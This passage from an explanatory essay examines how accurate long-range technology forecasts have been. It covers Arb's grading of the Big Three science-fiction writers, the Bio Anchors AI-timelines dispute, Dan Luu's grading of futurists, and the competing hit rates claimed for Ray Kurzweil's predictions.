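Arb also moved Asimov's 1990 forecast of permanent cities in space to the unresolved group after a reader asked why he would have expected them within ten years, and it turned out that he hadn't given that date. But it refused to upgrade his forecasts of laser communication and three-dimensional television to near misses. The data collector agreed with the complaint that most of the entries are very far from modern forecasting questions with clear answers. Corrections like these can move a hit rate by a point or two, but they can't fix the vagueness of the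 original texts.

Another reader questioned the choice of authors. Writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have dropped out of fashion, in which case only fairly good forecasters could have become the Big Three. The reader said that C. S. Lewis's space novels had lost standing as science fiction because of their implausible picture of other planets. Someone else added that Asimov was already a well-known commentator on the future, not a random clever person. Karnofsky didn't choose the three for the nonfiction forecasts that Arb graded, but his method can't rule out this indirect selection. The effect doesn't seem to have been very strong, since Heinlein made the list despite getting nearly all his difficult forecasts wrong.

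If grading took less work, researchers could run the same test on many more people and depend less on these three writers. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer, describes a trial in which the organisation Sage used a language model to extract and grade forecasts from one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten of the 14 forecasts Arb had identified and gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. Where the grades differed, the model was usually harsher.

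This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's, and reported a single run that seemed representative. Even the more consistent of the two models Spicer tried extracted anywhere from 12 to 17 forecasts per run. Spicer also didn't have the model rate difficulty, expecting that to be harder, so the trial doesn't address the main problem with the human grading. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, from January 2025, Spicer (2025) hoped to automate most of the remaining steps and grade many more people, but no larger set of results seems to have followed.

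### From novelists to forecasts of AI

Karnofsky wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thinks the three novelists were mostly guessing off the cuff, without probabilities and with little reasoning. The AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and most of the people who wrote the reports had done calibration training. He therefore expects the AI forecasts to be more reliable, but he would take the possibility of transformative AI seriously even if they might be as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's.

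The second argument is attractive because an AI forecast that is equally likely to resemble Asimov's difficult forecasts or Heinlein's would have about a 27% chance of being right, which is high for such a large event. But this assumes that AI forecasts belong in the same class as theirs. One reader pointed out that machines doing science far faster than people, or human minds running on computers, are much wilder ideas than anything on Karnofsky's list of examples, so a hit rate based on forecasts like telephones with screens may not apply to them.

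The forecasts graded so far offer little support for the claim that more care brings more accuracy. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a serious professional work, came true, almost the same as Asimov's rate. The documents Muehlhauser chose because their authors had made a real effort scored 35%. These results show no large benefit from effort, but they don't show that effort is useless, because the studies had different rules and graded different forecasts.

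John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the extra work might do harm. He guessed that the AI forecasts would turn out somewhat worse than the novelists', because the AI forecasters were partly trying to look respectable. He suggested consultancies and think tanks as a better comparison. His example was an Open Philanthropy report on nanotechnology that opens with an official government definition and then relies heavily on reports from official bodies. Arb's data collector replied that Open Philanthropy was quite willing to publish strange ideas, and that the novelists had a large bias towards being entertaining. Wentworth's example doesn't show that this style of writing makes forecasts less accurate, and he said he wasn't going to argue the larger case there. The graded think-tank forecasts don't settle the question either. The 1964 RAND report did badly in Mullins's study,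 but Kott and Perconti's much more successful set also included a think-tank report.

Luu was objecting to the model in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much. Karnofsky summarised the result as a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

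According to Luu, most of the variation in the model's answer comes from one input, how far the cost of computing falls after 2025. If the cost stops falling, the model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If computing becomes free and unlimited, it gives 88%. The report expected a millionfold improvement and treated a ten-thousandfold one as conservative. Luu thought that someone without deep knowledge of computer chips had made these numbers up, and that hundreds of pages of modelling then made a guess look like a finding. He would have had more confidence in a plain guess, because its uncertainty would at least have been obvious.

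Events since then have partly supported him, though not on the input he chose. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that the report's premises were "impressively correct" and its conclusion about twenty years too late. He notes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in what developers can get from the same amount of computation, which ran at about 200% a year. At that rate the same computation goes about 240 times as far after five years, enough to move a forecast by decades. Wentworth's explanation could also fit, since an author who expected ridicule for an early date might have been slow to question inputs that gave a later one, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

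Expected dates are now much earlier than 2055. By 2022 Cotra had brought hers forward to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another's by a similar amount. This milestone, which is narrower than the one in Bio Anchors, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

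A change in expectations does not show whether a forecast was right. Bio Anchors gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, so even an arrival in 2028 would have been unlikely under its forecast, but not impossible. The AI Futures Project's mid-2028 date is also a forecast, and it cannot be checked yet.

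## Dan Luu's grading of futurists, and the dispute over Kurzweil

In 2022 Luu graded people known for describing the future, and they did much worse than Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who wrote about it as a sideline. He had been reading forecasts about the next 10 to 50 years, and hardly any of the forecasters had been forecasting long enough to have a track record. So he set out to judge their methods instead, by finding out which methods had worked in the past and later checking which ones today's forecasters use.

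To avoid picking the names himself, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out a few, such as Stephen Hawking, who had made hardly any forecasts he could grade. For most of the others, he read part of one famous book and graded its forecasts on his own, as written. If a forecast joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. He skipped statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them false. He was lenient in one respect, counting a forecast as correct even if the forecaster's reason for it was wrong.

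Nobody on the list did well, so Luu had no successes to compare with the failures. He added some people whose forecasts he remembered as accurate, and acknowledges that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

| Forecaster | What Luu looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his forecasts for 1985 to 2019 | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Introduction and one chapter of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
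| Michio Kaku, physicist | First part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Alvin Toffler, author | Part of *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |
| John Naisbitt, author | Part of *Megatrends* | Mostly too vague to score |
| Steve Yegge, programmer (added) | A 2004 essay | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist (added) | Caplan's own count of his bets | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Microsoft executives (added) | Internal memos from the 1990s | No score; general vision very good |

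Three others on the list, Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill, had made few forecasts that Luu could judge by 2022, and he found none of those correct.

Some of these scores are based on very few forecasts. Luu says Kaku's 3% would be 6% if half-credit forecasts got full credit, so his entire score must come from one half-credit forecast out of about 17. Luu also counted many of Kaku's failures as one, because they all assumed that a microprocessor would cost a tenth of a cent by 2020. Luu found only one concrete forecast by Naisbitt, and it was wrong, but he thought Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than almost any other futurist's on the list.

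### Luu's explanation

Luu thinks the futurists failed partly because each applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kaku's big idea was quantum physics. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but not optical fibre, because he regarded fibre as a quantum technology and microprocessors as something older. Kurzweil and Toffler's big idea was accelerating growth. Toffler pointed out that the top speed of travel had doubled from 400 to 800 miles an hour between 1938 and 1958 and reached 4,000 soon afterwards. His argument that the future would bring bewildering change assumed that such trends would continue, but several of them were about to stop.

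Kurzweil extrapolated life expectancy in the same way. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year every year within ten years. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from fewer early deaths in poorer countries, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live.

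Dixon's telephone forecast shows how someone can get a trend right and still draw the wrong conclusion. In 1998 he correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, and he inferred that people would buy many more of them. By 2005, he wrote, most households in wealthy nations would have several phone numbers, and most executives would have far more lines at home than they then had at work. But a low price doesn't make a second or third line useful, and mobile phones gave people separate numbers without extra wiring. Dixon had expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did, so he had a reason to doubt his forecast.

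He made the opposite kind of mistake about call charges. He forecast flat-rate calls to anywhere in the world because he thought measuring each call would come to cost too much compared with the call itself. Luu marked this correct, since people can now call anywhere through an app. But a record of who called whom takes almost no storage, and phone companies still keep one.

The other faults Luu describes are shallow knowledge and a failure to review past errors. By the late 1990s, university courses were teaching that improvements in computer performance would get harder, but most of the futurists wrote as if the improvements would continue indefinitely. Pessimists did no better in a quick, informal check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed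 the text to "1970s and 1980s", and he later denied having made predictions.

Luu thinks the people he added succeeded because they knew their fields in detail and examined their mistakes. Microsoft's executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, and that Microsoft could lose its dominance as a result. They also wrote frankly about their own failures. Their memos had once struck Luu as eerily prescient, but after he joined Google in 2013, many trends that outsiders had missed seemed fairly obvious from the inside.

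### Does expertise explain the difference?

This explanation is plausible, and Luu notes that it resembles Tetlock's account of good forecasters. But his evidence can't show that expertise made the difference, because he chose the comparison group for having been right, which leaves out experts who were wrong. He mentions one such expert, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share. Luu thinks Ballmer's information was as good as his predecessors' had been a decade earlier.

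Kurzweil is another awkward case for Luu's judgment that the futurists' knowledge was shallow. He founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985. He later developed commercial speech recognition systems, and in 1999 he forecast that in 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. He was an expert in speech recognition and still got its timing badly wrong. Kaku was a physicist who had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. Luu based his judgment on the futurists' writing, which he read already knowing the outcomes.

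The two groups also forecast over different time spans. Yegge's forecasts were mostly about the next five to ten years, while many of Kaku's were about 2020, 23 years ahead. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range forecasts were nowhere near 50% correct either, and Dixon's support this. For example, Dixon predicted that by 2000 a scanner in the rubbish bin would reorder food as people used it up. A shorter horizon therefore can't explain the whole gap in accuracy.

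Differences in ambition may explain more of the gap in accuracy. Yegge mostly forecast moderate changes in software, the field he worked in, whereas the futurists described a transformed society. Caplan usually bets against people who make extreme claims. This takes good judgment, and most of his bets were at even odds, but he was also lucky at least once. He bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. As Luu says, someone using this approach will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's 100% and Kaku's 3% are therefore scores for very different kinds of predictions.

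To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would have to ask experts and non-experts the same questions. Tetlock's 25-year study did this for politics and found that expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Nobody seems to have done this for long-range technology forecasts.

### Why Kurzweil scores 86% or 7%

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. No other set of forecasts by a living futurist in these disputes has been graded as often.

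In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the forecast to come true within a year or a couple of years. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, reports that earlier in 2010 Kurzweil had counted only 108 forecasts for 2009 in the same book and credited himself with 102 of them, or 94%.

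Luu came across the 86% in an article by Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The article cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded an archived copy of the list from that time. He judged 4 of 59 predictions correct (7%), or 7 of 62 if a few borderline items count. Wikipedia's list, which draws on more than one book and includes forecasts for 1985 and 2019, differs from the set of 147, so Luu's 7% doesn't directly refute the 86%.

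The two sets overlap, and the grades for the shared forecasts depend heavily on how the grader reads ordinary words. Kurzweil forecast that computers in 2009 would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to books. He marked this "essentially correct". Luu marked a shorter version wrong because only the book-sized computers were in use. Kurzweil defends his forecast of displays in eyeglasses by saying that some existed. Luu replies that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so Kurzweil can't have meant a few specialised uses. Kurzweil also marked as correct a forecast that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as part of his evidence.

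Rennie points out that Kurzweil accuses critics of reading him too literally but defends several forecasts by their exact wording. The complaint is fair, and few independent graders would rate Kurzweil's forecasts as he does.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a more independent answer, so he divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he reported that 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false".

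Armstrong had first graded ten randomly chosen forecasts and found five of them true to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten put the share at 10% to 20%. The reader thought the results differed mainly because Armstrong gave credit when most of a forecast was right, while the reader required every part to be right. The reader's rule is much the same as Luu's, and it penalises Kurzweil heavily because he often makes several claims in one sentence.

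### One set of votes, two hit rates

Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades. Of these grades, 12% were "true", 12% were "weakly true" and 52% were "false". These are percentages of grades, so they don't show how many statements most graders considered true. If 12% of graders had called every statement true and the rest had called every one false, 12% of the grades would still be "true", although no statement would have come close to a majority.

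Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement. Only three of the 105 statements (3%) had an average that rounds to 1. The best average, 1.3, was for a forecast that there would still be a human underclass.

Averaging sets a very high bar, however. The lowest possible grade is 1, so disagreement can only push the average up. If a share *p* of the graders say "false" and everyone else says "true", the average is

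1 + 4*p*

The average stays below 1.5 only if *p* is below one in eight. With 34 graders, 30 votes for "true" and four for "false" give an average of 1.47, which rounds to "true". With 29 and five, the average is 1.59, so the statement doesn't count as true even though 85% of the graders called it true. Taking the most common grade for each statement gives 14 true statements out of 105, and taking the median gives six.

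Averaging moves statements from both ends of the scale into the middle. At the "false" end, only 32 statements, or 30%, averaged 4.5 or more, although 52% of the votes were for "false". Neither the 3% nor the 12% should therefore be used alone as Kurzweil's hit rate.

Karnofsky relied on the pooled votes, in which true and false grades were about equal for the 2009 predictions, but false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. He judged Kurzweil's record to be between "mediocre" and "fine", with predictions that were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

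Luu objects that Karnofsky overstated Kurzweil's accuracy in two ways, by treating shares of votes as shares of forecasts and by counting "weakly true" as a success. Luu is right about the votes, but that mistake also counted against Kurzweil. Karnofsky also wrote that 52% of the 2019 predictions were flatly false, while Luu's method gives 30%. Luu adds that volunteers skipped many statements, which makes the pooled figures unreliable. This is a serious problem for the 2009 predictions, which received only about three grades each, but less so for the 2019 predictions, where 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything.

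Luu objects to the grade "weakly true" because he considers anything short of "true" to be false as written. Sometimes it is, but a grader may also choose "weakly true" because the wording is vague. One of the 2019 statements said that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used. Its most common grade was "true", but its average was about 2.5, apparently because the volunteers disagreed about what "widely used" meant. The averaging method would therefore reject a forecast similar to one that Luu, under his own strict grading, counted among Kurzweil's few hits.

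None of these methods rescues the 2019 forecasts, most of which were wrong. For 2009 the independent grades are better, though far below 86%.

### Was Kurzweil right but early?

Kurzweil's main defence is that his critics care too much about dates. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person, before the end of 2029. In a film that Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, since Kapor's objection was never that the date was four years too early. Karnofsky similarly thinks that if advanced AI makes this the most important century, Kurzweil will look "pretty prescient, just on the early side".

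The argument has some force for readers who care more about what is coming than about when. Luu agrees that someone whose bold forecasts were all ten years early would be worth listening to, even after losing every bet. But he found that Kurzweil's correct forecasts were mostly dull ones, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse. Getting those right doesn't justify giving him credit for boldness.

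The defence is also hard to refute. Inventions usually stay invented, so a list of forecast inventions can only look better as the years pass. Kurzweil has also moved some of his dates. In 2001 he expected life expectancy to start rising by more than a year every year by 2011. By 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, so over 15 years his predicted date had moved back by 18 years.

Speech translation is a better case for him. He forecast translating telephones for the early 2000s, and then forecast that they would be in common use by 2009. He defended the later forecast by citing phone apps that came out that year. Luu marked the earlier one wrong and wrote in 2022 that such translations were still "comically bad", though good enough to help a tourist get around. (He was more generous to a forecast that translation machines would be much better by 2019 and "routinely used in conversations".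 He marked it correct because they had improved, although his rule for "and" should have made him check the routine use as well.)

By late 2026 the technology had improved a great deal. Google Translate offers live spoken translation on ordinary phones, and GadgetBond's *Google Translate adds two handy live translation features* (2026) describes an update that lets iPhone users hear it through the earpiece, as in a normal call. Jennings (2026), in *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, found the translation from a $129 pair of earbuds excellent, but the spoken version arrived about seven seconds late and needed a good signal. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, calls the technology "far from mature". People can now hold a slow conversation across languages by phone, so Kurzweil was right about what would be possible, but his date of 2009 was too early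 by well over a decade.

That delay matters by Kurzweil's own standard. He says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his products to suit the world as it would be when he finished them. Rennie observed that anyone who had planned a 1990s business around widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music in every artistic field, which Luu thought was not even close to true in spirit. Programs that produce pictures and songs from a written request have since become common, only a few years late. Kurzweil also expected that by then computers would do most of the driving, people would be banned from driving unassisted on highways, and carbon nanotubes would have replaced silicon as the main material for computing. None of this had happened by late 2026.

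A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested in 2020 that Kurzweil's forecasts about software were much better than those about hardware and biology, and these cases fit that pattern. The delays vary too much for anyone to correct his dates by adding a fixed number of years or doubling the wait, though some readers of the 2019 grades proposed that he is always about ten years early, and others that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Translation took more than twice as long as he forecast in the 1990s, computer art took only slightly longer than he forecast, and there is still no sign of a ban on human drivers.
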